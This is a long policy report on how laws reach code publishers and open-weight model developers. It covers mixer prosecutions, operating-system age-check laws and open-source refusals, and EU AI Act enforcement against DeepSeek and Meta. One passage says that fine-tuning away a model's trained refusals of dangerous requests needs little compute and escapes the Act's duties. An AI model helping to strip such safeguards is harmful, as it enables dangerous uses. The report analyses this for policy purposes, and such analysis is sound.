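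In August 2023, American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions, and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm, who lived in Washington State, stood trial in New York. His lawyers said he had only written code. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case because prosecutors accused him of using the code to run a business, which included a website and a network of paid go-betweens who handled withdrawals.

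On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the other two charges, so prosecutors could retry him on them. In September his lawyers asked the judge to set the verdict aside.

In April 2025, while Storm was awaiting trial, the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for their users' crimes or for unwitting breaches of regulations. In his case, they dropped the claim that he should have registered the business but kept the claim that he knew it was moving criminal money.

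### Samourai Wallet

Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill ran Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin app. Its mixing feature, Whirlpool, combined equal payments from several users into one transaction, so that an outsider could not tell whose coins went where. Users kept the keys to their own money throughout, but the company's server had to find the participants and assemble each transaction. The company charged for this, and prosecutors put its mixing fees at about $4.5 million.

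American authorities arrested Rodriguez in April 2024 and had Hill arrested in Portugal. They also seized the website and, with help from Iceland, the servers. Whirlpool stopped working immediately, whereas Tornado Cash had kept running without its founders. Rodriguez and Hill had publicly encouraged criminals to use their service, which weakened any claim that they were only defending privacy.

Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run a business that transmitted money they knew to be criminal, and prosecutors dropped a more serious laundering charge. That November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four. They also had to give up more than $6 million. Because they pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether a company that never holds its users' money is a money transmitter. Officials at FinCEN, the Treasury agency that regulates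 money transmitters, had told the prosecutors in 2023 that the men's company, Samourai, probably was not one.

After the arrests, anonymous programmers made a fork of Samourai's source code called Ashigaru and later set up their own server for mixing. As with the gun files, people who are harder to find replaced developers who had known names and a company.

### Is a developer safe who only publishes?

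Many programmers believe that the law can punish someone for running a service but not for publishing code. The mixer prosecutions give this some support. In 2019 guidance, FinCEN said that people who use anonymising software to provide a service are money transmitters, but those who only supply the software are not. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that writing code without bad intent was not a crime. Nobody prosecuted Green for reposting the Tornado Cash code.

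| Person or company | Writing, publishing or running a service? | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Distributed | Publishing files; no criminal charge | Supreme Court petition pending, December 2026 |
| Pertsev | Laundering, through a tool he helped design and run | Released from prison to prepare appeal, February 2025 |
| Storm | Running a service for money | Asked judge to set verdict aside, September 2025 |
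| Semenov | Same charges as Storm | Left on the sanctions list, March 2025 |
| Rodriguez and Hill | Running a service for money | Sentenced to five and four years, November 2025 |
| Sterlingov (Bitcoin Fog) | Running a service for money | Conviction upheld, September 2026 |

Roman Sterlingov's case is the simplest. His service, Bitcoin Fog, took customers' coins, mixed them and sent them back for a fee, and a judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. His appeal, reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, was about the location of the trial and the reliability of the evidence tracing the service to him, not free speech. Storm and the Samourai founders are harder to classify because they never held anyone's money. They came within the law because of the websites, servers and fees connected to their code, and their knowledge of crime.

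The belief fails when a legislature bans publication itself. New Jersey's law, the federal gun-file rule and the American ban on supplying tools like DeCSS all apply to someone who only gives a file away. The mixer developers' legal risk depended on the services they ran only because no law banned publishing a mixer.

For AI weights, the difference is between uploading a model and selling access to it. A volunteer who uploads an unmarked image model and earns nothing has little in common with Rodriguez or Storm. If a company publishes the same model and also charges for a website that runs it, a prosecutor can use its fees, customers and records. But a model-level rule applies to whoever supplies the model, so the volunteer could break it by uploading the file, just as a publisher of gun files can.

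## GrapheneOS, Linux and the laws requiring age checks in operating systems

Laws that require age checks in operating systems, such as Windows, Android or Linux, are the closest existing parallel to a law that requires a feature in an AI model. Brazil has required operating system providers to find out their users' ages since 17 March 2026, and California will do so from 1 January 2027. Several open-source projects refused, denied that the laws applied to them or tried to exclude users covered by them. In August 2026 California's legislature voted, with no votes against, to exempt most of these projects.

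### What the laws require

California's law is the Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025 as AB 1043. It uses the operating system to tell apps roughly how old the user is. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, describes how this should work:

1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system asks for the user's birth date or age. A parent answers for a child.
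2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request the bracket. The operating system sends it through a programming interface, without any more personal information than necessary.
4. The developer then legally knows the user's age range and cannot claim ignorance under other laws that protect children. It must rely on the bracket unless it has clear and convincing information that the bracket is wrong.

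The age given in the first step is self-declared, and nobody checks it. The committee acknowledges in its analysis that a child can easily lie when a website asks for a birth date. Identity documents are more reliable, but people would have to send them to dozens of companies, and many teenagers have none. Software that estimates age from a face or from behaviour needs a lot of data and performs worst near the age limits. California settled for asking once, when a parent may be setting up the device. A provider that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable if the stated age is false.

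Age verification means checking a user's claimed age against other evidence. Brazil's law, known as the Digital ECA, is stricter about this than California's. It requires operating systems and app stores to establish users' ages by methods that can withstand an audit, and a typed birth date may not be enough. Providers that fail to implement age verification face fines of up to R$50 million (about $9.5 million) per violation, according to Tom's Hardware's *GrapheneOS refuses to comply with new age verification laws for operating systems*. Utah, Texas and Louisiana have also passed laws requiring verification, but they put the duty on app stores, which must get a parent's approval before a minor downloads an app, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*.

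More than 400 computer scientists signed an open letter against such laws. Critics argue that the laws create surveillance infrastructure while doing little for children, who can easily get around self-declaration. The surveillance charge is weak against California's law as written, since an app learns only which of four age brackets a user falls into. The charge is stronger as a prediction, because once every operating system can send users' ages to apps, a later legislature could demand proof of age without having to build anything new.

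A company like Apple or Microsoft can meet California's requirements with modest engineering work. They are harder to meet for Linux, which comes in hundreds of versions called distributions. Each combines software from thousands of independent programmers, and often no company is in charge. AB 1043 defines an operating system provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls the operating system software" on a computer or phone. Read literally, this could include a volunteer who contributes code to Debian, or even someone who administers their own laptop.

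### How the projects responded

GrapheneOS is a more private and secure version of Android, developed by a Canadian nonprofit, the GrapheneOS Foundation. Soon after Brazil's law took effect, its developers announced that they would not comply and promised that anyone in the world could keep using it "without requiring personal information, identification or an account". If regulations kept GrapheneOS devices from being sold in some region, they wrote, "so be it". The promise rules out California's question about age as well as Brazil's stricter check, so the developers object to more than identity documents.

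This was conscientious refusal, though not yet a breach of California's law, which had not taken effect. It may have breached Brazil's Digital ECA, if that law covers a Canadian foundation that lets Brazilians download free software. The developers of DB48X, open-source software for pocket calculators, published a similar legal notice stating that it "does not, cannot and will not implement age verification". Inability is a separate defence from refusal, and a good one for a calculator.

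Ageless Linux came closer to civil disobedience. It publishes a script that converts Debian into a system that identifies itself as Ageless Linux and disables a field for storing the user's birth date. The project calls this "a preemptive statement of noncompliance" and offers the script in two modes, "standard" and "flagrant". It also gives instructions for building a $12 Linux device, which it describes as "civil disobedience hardware", for people to hand to children. Giving one to a child in California after the law takes effect could turn the protest into an actual violation affecting an identifiable child. The project is public and political, as Rawls required of civil disobedience. Its organisers have not yet faced a penalty, so it is unclear whether they would accept one.

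The developers of MidnightBSD, a small Unix-like operating system, openly tried to evade Brazilian law by changing its licence to ban users in Brazil. A licence term cannot stop anyone from downloading a file, and a Brazilian regulator might not accept it as a defence. The developers also prepared to follow the rules. On 9 March 2026 they added a background program that handles users' ages and can restrict which software packages different age groups may install. It is on by default. According to Ageless Linux, MidnightBSD was the first operating system to ship its own age verification feature.

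Ageless Linux promptly published a guide to removing the age-signal feature. Its guides also explain how to install substitutes for the missing parts so that apps expecting an age signal keep working. AB 1043 places no duty on users, so someone who removes the feature from their own computer does not break the law unless a court reads the word "controls" literally. A developer can therefore comply without ensuring that the feature stays on any particular machine. A watermark built into a downloadable image model has the same weakness, because users can remove it.

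The makers of two Linux distributions, Zorin OS and Garuda Linux, instead denied that these laws had any authority over them. If they are right, the laws give them no duty that they could refuse, so their position is more like Zimmermann's legal defence in the PGP investigation than like a manifesto. The argument is probably stronger for Garuda, which gives its system away, than for Zorin, an Irish business that also sells a paid edition. Courts can often claim authority over a foreign company that sells to local customers.

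Other Linux programmers began preparing to comply. They added an optional birth date field to systemd, the program that starts and manages other software on most Linux distributions. Under the leading proposal, apps would request an age range through a common interface, which would calculate the range from that field. Distributions could use the field if their lawyers told them to, but none had yet put an age check into operation when Ageless Linux described the plan.

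| Project | Response | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| GrapheneOS | Promised never to require personal information; accepted lost device sales | Conscientious refusal |
| DB48X | Published a notice that it cannot and will not check ages | Conscientious refusal, and a claim of inability |
| Ageless Linux | Published removal tools and plans for a device to give to children | Civil disobedience, once a law applies |
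| MidnightBSD (licence) | Banned users in Brazil | Evasion, done openly |
| MidnightBSD (software) | Added an age program, on by default | Compliance |
| Zorin OS and Garuda Linux | Denied that the laws reached them | Legal dispute; refusal if they are wrong |
| systemd | Added an optional birth date field | Preparation for compliance |

### What a penalty would mean for a volunteer project

California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each affected child if a violation is negligent, and up to $7,500 if it is intentional. If 1,000 children in California used a Linux distribution that never asks their age, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million for negligence or $7.5 million for an intentional violation. Civil disobedience requires openness, but a project that had announced its refusal could hardly claim negligence, so being open would triple its maximum penalty.

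Suppose also that the project receives $100,000 a year in donations, which would be generous for a small distribution. The higher penalty would equal 75 years of donations, and even with only 14 affected children it would exceed a year's worth. For a project with so little money, this threat is not much more of a deterrent than a $200,000 penalty, since either would bankrupt it. But it could frighten individual contributors far more, because the law applies to any "person or entity" that develops an operating system, and volunteers for a project without its own legal entity have no corporate protection from a lawsuit.

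The attorney general would also have to show how many children the violation affected. A company that runs user accounts has records that would help, but a distribution that people download anonymously has none, and its refusal to comply means that nobody has recorded any ages. A court could still penalise a violation involving a few identified children, but the multimillion-dollar totals depend on evidence that may not exist.

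California would also have trouble collecting the money abroad. AB 1043 provides only for civil penalties, so the state would need a Canadian court's help to collect one from the GrapheneOS Foundation, and courts in common-law countries have traditionally declined to enforce other governments' penalties. Tom's Hardware raises the case of Samourai Wallet, whose developers were imprisoned in the United States even though one of them had been living in Portugal. They faced criminal charges, however, and governments extradite people for crimes. Intermediaries might be easier to reach. GrapheneOS publishes its source code on GitHub, which is based in San Francisco. The Act broadly defines an app store as a website that helps people download other developers' applications, and GitHub could conceivably fit that definition.

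California could not have penalised anyone for refusing to comply by early December 2026, because its requirements had not yet taken effect. Brazilian officials could have, but it is unclear whether they have tried.

### Motorola gives regulators a company to reach

GrapheneOS had previously supported only Google's Pixel phones. A typical user bought a Pixel and replaced Google's version of Android with GrapheneOS. Regulators could require Google to put an age check in the system it shipped, but they would have had trouble blaming Google for what the owner installed afterwards.

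On 2 March 2026, the same month as the refusal, GrapheneOS and Motorola announced a long-term partnership to bring the operating system to future Motorola phones. Tom's Hardware expected the first in 2027. If Motorola sells phones with GrapheneOS preinstalled, it will have to follow the law wherever it sells them or keep them out of some markets. Motorola has offices, stock and revenue in those markets, and it would not want to risk its large sales of ordinary Android phones there. A Brazilian regulator could therefore put much more pressure on Motorola than on a foundation in Canada.

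Motorola could use GrapheneOS's open licence to make a fork with an age check, though the developers might object if it carried their name. It could also sell a compatible phone with ordinary Android and leave buyers to install GrapheneOS themselves. That would protect Motorola without requiring anything of the developers, but most people never replace the operating system on a phone. The developers have said they would rather lose sales than give in. They would then lose the chance to reach people who want privacy but don't want to install an operating system.

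The same goes for a developer of open-weight models that signs a deal with a cloud company or a phone maker. The deal brings users who would never download the weights themselves, and it also brings a partner that has to obey local law.

### How open source won an exemption

Colorado and California both moved to exempt open-source software soon after the refusals. On 3 March 2026, Colorado's senate passed SB26-051, an age-signal bill with requirements similar to California's. The bill came to include an open-source exemption, which a later Californian amendment mirrored, according to techyes' *Linux could get an age verification exemption in California*.

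The argument started after California had enacted AB 1043, which passed with overwhelming support from both parties and the backing of Google and Meta. In March, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) observed that the technology press had only recently begun asking what the statute meant by an "operating system". Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote the statute, had introduced an amending bill, AB 1856, on 11 February.

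CyberInsider reports that Wicks introduced AB 1856 because of concerns from Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Governor Gavin Newsom had asked legislators to fix problems raised by streaming services and video game companies. Families often share one streaming account across several devices, so the age of a device's owner may reveal little about who is watching. The committee's analysis, written for a hearing on 21 April, describes no exemption for open source. However, the bill already limited the duty to operating systems with an account setup feature, which the committee explained would leave out systems that "do not or are unable to" provide one.

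An amendment of 18 May added the open-source exemption, according to Linuxiac's *California Bill Adds Open-Source Carve-Out to Age Verification Rules*. At that point the bill would also have extended the age signals to web browsers and websites, and EFF still opposed it. Legislators dropped the extension over the summer. In July EFF withdrew its opposition and thanked Wicks for listening to advocates. After further amendments on 21 August, the Senate passed the bill 39–0 on 26 August, and the Assembly accepted the changes 69–0 the next day.

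It is unconfirmed whether Newsom signed the bill. The last action listed in LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026) is the Assembly's vote on 27 August, after which staff prepared the final copy for the governor. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that Newsom had until 30 September to act, and that any bill he neither signed nor vetoed by then became law without his signature. AB 1856 is therefore law unless he vetoed it. A veto would be surprising, because he had asked for changes to the Act himself and nobody in either house had voted against the final version. AB 1043 will take effect in January either way, but a veto would leave Linux distributions subject to the original definition.

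### How broad the exemption is

AB 1856 keeps the old definition of an operating system provider but exempts anyone who supplies an operating system, or just an application, under "license terms that permit a recipient to copy, redistribute ...". The GPL, MIT, BSD and Apache licences, which cover most open-source software, meet this test, according to Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law*. Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and Arch would therefore not have to ask users their age.

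The bill also excludes software components that nobody offers to consumers as standalone apps, which covers most of what a Linux distribution downloads in the background. It separately excludes stores for browser extensions and other add-ons. It does not explicitly exclude Linux software repositories, from which users install programs. But an app store's main duty is to pass on the age signal it receives from the operating system, and an exempt operating system would not send one.

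The wording may exempt far more than Linux. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the exemption covers the distributor rather than a particular product, and that distributing an open-source application is enough to qualify. Microsoft distributes PowerToys, a set of Windows utilities, under the MIT licence, and Google publishes most of Android's source code under the Apache licence. Read literally, the wording could exempt both companies for everything they make, including Windows and the version of Android that comes on most phones.

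A court would probably reject that reading. Apple distributes open-source software too, so the reading would exempt the companies that supply nearly every phone and computer in California. The rest of AB 1856 sets out in detail what operating system providers must do, which would be pointless if hardly any of them had to comply. If legislators had wanted to exempt Apple, Google and Microsoft, they could have done so more simply. But the sentence doesn't explicitly limit the exemption to the open-source system itself, so a court would have to read that limit into it. Neither a court nor the attorney general has interpreted the sentence yet.

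A narrower reading still leaves Motorola a useful exemption. If it distributed GrapheneOS under an open licence, it could sell GrapheneOS phones in California without an age check and add one to its other phones. This would not help it in Brazil. But MidnightBSD might endanger its exemption if it extended its ban on Brazilian users to Californians, because Californians who received a copy would no longer have permission to redistribute or change it.

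The same wording would exempt even more in a law about AI. It requires the licence to let people copy, share and modify the software, but not to allow every use. A model's licence could therefore forbid military use, for example, and still qualify. If the exemption applied to the company rather than the model, the largest AI companies could also qualify by publishing one small model.

### Refusal, lobbying or an unworkable rule

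The refusals came before California's exemption, but there is little evidence that they caused it. In May EFF credited "public outrage", and Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age-verification law after backlash* gave a similar explanation. That outrage included GrapheneOS's widely noticed announcement, along with complaints from many people who did not distribute an operating system. No account of the negotiations shows Wicks or the committee responding to a threat of disobedience. A refusal by a Canadian project with no sales to lose in California would have given them little reason to do so.

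The evidence for lobbying is stronger. EFF opposed the bill, asked for specific changes and withdrew its opposition after getting some of them. Browser makers and website operators also got the part of the bill that applied to them removed. Technology industry groups had argued that websites had no clear way to carry out the duty. The industry won this change without announcing that it would break the law, which suggests that open-source developers might also have won without refusing to comply.

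The developers also had a good practical case. Legislators had already accepted in April that some operating systems could not offer the required account setup. A large distribution could comply by adding a question about age, as MidnightBSD showed. But the duty fell on a "provider", and for many distributions nobody could identify the provider or stop someone else from removing the feature. With the exemption, the state did not have to settle in court who the provider was.

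California also had little to lose by giving way. Most children use phones and computers running software from Apple, Google or Microsoft, and the Act still covers those companies on any sensible reading. Legislators could therefore exempt Linux and keep almost all of the law's intended effect. The exemption would have weakened the law much more if a large share of children had been using Linux. Open-weight models are already popular with businesses and individuals, so a similar exemption from a rule about AI models would leave a much larger gap.

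## The EU AI Act's duties on model providers, and providers outside Europe

The European Union's AI Act also exempts open source, but more narrowly than California's age-check law does. An open-source developer of a general-purpose AI model must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and developers of the most powerful models get no exemption. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and to ask a developer to recall a model. Those powers matter to a company with European customers, but a distributor with no European presence could ignore most of them. A recall also cannot retrieve copies that other people have already made.

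### Who counts as a provider

The Act puts its model-level duties on providers. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide from the Linux Foundation's European branch, quotes the definition. A provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". This applies inside or outside the EU, so a volunteer in Canada or a company in Hangzhou can become a provider by offering Europeans a free download.

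The model must also be general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines' criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. Many hobby models are trained with fewer operations than that.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face is not the provider of models that other people upload, since it did not develop them and does not publish them as its own. Someone who mirrors an unchanged copy is probably not a provider either. If so, the Act's duties on model providers do not apply to two of the kinds of distributor that keep a model available after its developer has stopped offering it.

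Developers outside Europe can also decline the role of provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, when a company builds a foreign model into a product and sells it in the EU, the original developer is still the provider unless it explicitly excluded use in the EU. In that case, the company that built the product becomes the provider. Some developers have written such exclusions. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models does not apply in the EU, and Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights from people and companies based there.

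MidnightBSD banned users in Brazil without any assurance that a regulator would accept the exclusion. The EU guidelines do accept such exclusions, but they move the provider's duties to a business that European regulators can reach. A European who ignores the licence and runs the model at home does not take on those duties, so private use continues as before.

### What open source is excused from

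The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the official text of the four basic duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities if they ask;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright owners who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
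- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using an official template.

Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before offering a model there. Article 55 places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones. These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

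| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

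To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. California's exemption does not require freedom of use, so a licence that restricts who can use a model might qualify there but not in Europe. One example is Meta's Llama licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Osborne adds that a developer who charges for a model loses the exemption, although posting it in an open repository does not by itself count as charging.

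According to the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, two duties remain because published weights do not show what data the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright.

According to the recitals, the Commission especially needs advance notice of plans to release a powerful model as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure once the model is freely available. A provider must test the model and reduce its risks while it still controls the only copy. If it cannot reduce a serious risk in a way that survives fine-tuning, it may in practice have to withhold the weights. The main objection to SB 1047 in California was that it could have the same effect.

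### Where the threshold falls

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Osborne cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 25 models above the threshold in February 2025.

The threshold was high enough at that time that DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which DeepSeek built its better-known R1, fell below it. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the parameters active for each token, or piece of text, by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. R1's extra training did not change this much. Unless the Commission designated it, R1 would count as an ordinary open-source model, and DeepSeek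 would owe only the policy and the summary.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk based on its training compute, not its size. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, overstates the burden when it says that advanced Chinese models with 70 billion or more parameters must meet all the systemic-risk duties. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and still falls below the compute threshold, though later Chinese models trained with more compute may exceed it.

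DeepSeek also has time to comply. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then generally have until 2 August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. A developer that has published no training summary for a model released before August 2025 is therefore not yet in breach, even if it publicly objects to the law.

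### When a modifier becomes a provider

People who fine-tune an open-weight model and upload the result rarely become providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If they can't find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary model, or a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk.

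A modifier who further trained all of DeepSeek-V3 would need almost five trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold. A typical fine-tuning run uses a tiny fraction of that. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, a large project for one hobbyist, would use about one five-thousandth of the compute needed.

The rule spares thousands of small projects from paperwork. It also means that someone who removes a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests usually has no duties under Articles 53 to 55, because removing them takes very little compute. That person could publish the modified model on Hugging Face with a manifesto without disobeying these articles. The original developer would have no way to stop this, even if they had complied with all three articles.

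### What each power could achieve against an absent distributor

Suppose a small laboratory outside Europe has published an open-weight model and refuses, on principle, to describe its training data. It has no European staff, assets or paying customers, and others have already mirrored the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would probably begin by requesting information.

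The Commission can demand documents and answers from a provider, and can fine one that ignores a formal request or replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But only the provider has the list of training data, and if its model qualifies as open source, it does not need a European representative who could receive the request.

A non-EU provider of a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative in the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute runs, the representative must keep the documentation for ten years, and must resign and tell the AI Office if the provider breaks the rules. This gives the Commission an early warning when a provider that cooperated at first stops complying, but a provider determined to refuse from the start would not appoint a representative.

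If a provider's answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office suspects a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out this power, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the details. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model. It can also require the provider to turn off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing.

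The power to evaluate a model depends least on the laboratory's help. Evaluators can download the model, and if the laboratory deletes its page, they can get it from the same mirrors that make a takedown order hard to enforce. They can test it for dangerous abilities on their own machines, where the laboratory cannot watch them. They still could not inspect the training data, the laboratory's internal tests or its unreleased models. Any finding that the model is dangerous would also come after its release.

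According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request.

If the laboratory decided to publish the training summary after all, it could do so within days, and the Commission would get everything it wanted. A request to reduce a risk would affect only the next version of the model. The laboratory could restrict the model by blocking European visitors, as Defense Distributed does with people in New Jersey, but Europeans could still download it from a mirror. Withdrawing the model would remove the most convenient source.

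Recall is the least useful of these measures against a file. The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling it, and the laboratory can do none of these to other people's copies. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission could not use it to order a host or a mirror to delete those copies.

In an emergency, the new procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it formally opens a case. It may keep a model off the market, for example, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. An order issued before an open-weight model's release could keep the weights private if the developer obeys it, but once the weights are out, an order could only slow their spread. Providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing a systemic-risk model, which gives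 it a chance to act in time, though a developer intending to defy the Act would have good reason not to notify it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, including a volunteer with no income. The fine must be proportionate, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it, so a volunteer would be unlikely to face a fine near the maximum.

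The laboratory could not escape a fine simply by waiting. The Commission has five years to impose one, but for a continuing infringement, that period starts only when the infringement ends. Once the fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and every attempt to enforce payment restarts that period. Courts in EU countries can enforce the fine against assets there, but the laboratory has none, so the Commission would face the same difficulty collecting abroad as California would with the GrapheneOS Foundation.

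A laboratory with an unpaid fine could not safely open a European office, sell a paid service there or accept investment from a company that cared about its legal record. But Article 101 provides for fines, not prison, so nobody would be extradited for refusing to publish a summary.

A formal finding could have more effect through the model's European users than through its developer. Huxiu reports that the engineering company Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software. A company like Siemens would hesitate to sell a product containing a model that the Commission had asked the developer to withdraw. Hosts might also remove the model even if the law did not clearly require it, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash's code.

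Europe's dependence on Chinese open-weight models could also make the Commission more cautious. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are evaluating these models on secure infrastructure. Companies have adopted them partly to avoid relying on American suppliers, who could cut them off. Downloading a model protects a company against both an American cutoff and a withdrawal ordered by Brussels.

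### Enforcement since August 2026

So far, the European Commission has enforced the Act mainly by asking questions. Before its powers took effect, it said it would still prefer to check compliance through technical discussions with providers. It has limited staff for anything more confrontational. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

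The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm acts as the European representative of AI providers. The requests showed that the office now expected providers to have their documents ready and a representative in place. Providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55.

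The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said these companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions. Many developers had published only brief information or none. If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can issue another, and a company that ignores the second request risks a fine.

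These requests concern the two duties that still apply to open-source developers. Virkkunen did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether any distribute open weights or are based outside Europe. She also described questions to developers of the most advanced models about preventing theft and monitoring use after release. Those questions suit closed models, because published weights no longer need protection from theft and their developer cannot monitor the copies.

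In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies sell access to closed models and have European customers, so they are the easiest kind of provider to discipline. How the Commission would treat a distributor of open weights with no presence in Europe remains untested.

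### DeepSeek and the Italian data protection authority

An Italian regulator had already confronted DeepSeek, an open-weight developer that denied its authority, over privacy, not the AI Act. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It published the weights under the permissive MIT licence and offered the model through a free app and website, which sent users' messages to the company.

On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies behind the service. It asked what personal data they collected, where the data came from, why and on what legal basis they used it, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what information they had used to train the model and, if they had collected personal data from websites, how they had informed the people concerned. The companies had 20 days to reply. By 29 January the app was no longer available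 in Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

The companies quickly replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient, ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data at once, and opened an investigation.

DeepSeek's argument was weak. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it, even for free. DeepSeek's app seems to qualify, since Italians could install and use it. Like the developers of Garuda Linux, the companies were disputing whether the law covered them, not refusing on principle to obey it.

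The order covered the service but not the model. Anyone in Italy could still download R1 from Hugging Face and run it themselves. Doing so sent no messages to China, so the Garante's main concern did not apply. Other companies could also offer the model. In February the American search company Perplexity published a modified version, R1 1776, trained to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons.

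The Garante never asked anyone to remove the weights, so their survival is poor evidence that regulators cannot remove a model. The case is better evidence that regulators can restrict access to a service. The app depended on two American companies that obey Italian regulators, and Italians lost easy access to it almost immediately, even though its developer conceded nothing.

DeepSeek was later more cooperative. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case about whether the company warned users clearly enough that its models' answers could be false. The authority closed it in early 2026 after DeepSeek committed to better warnings. A company that wants European users has a reason to negotiate even after denying that the law applies, while a volunteer who only uploads files has much less to gain from negotiating.

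DeepSeek would find it harder to argue under the AI Act that it does not operate in Europe, because the Act's definition of a provider expressly covers those who supply models free of charge from abroad. It could still refuse to answer the Commission, which would then have the same problem as the Garante, except that the case would concern the weights and there would be no app to remove.

### Meta and the Code of Practice

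In July 2025 Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, announced that it would not sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported. The Code is voluntary and describes one way of meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Under Article 53, a provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Meta therefore remained bound by the duties, although its announcement can look like the refusal of a conscientious objector.

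Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He objected to the Code's extra demands and implicitly accepted the Act as the standard.

Meta also had too much to lose to defy the Act lightly. It has its European headquarters in Dublin and a large advertising business across the EU. A 3% fine on its 2024 revenue of about $164 billion would be almost $5 billion.

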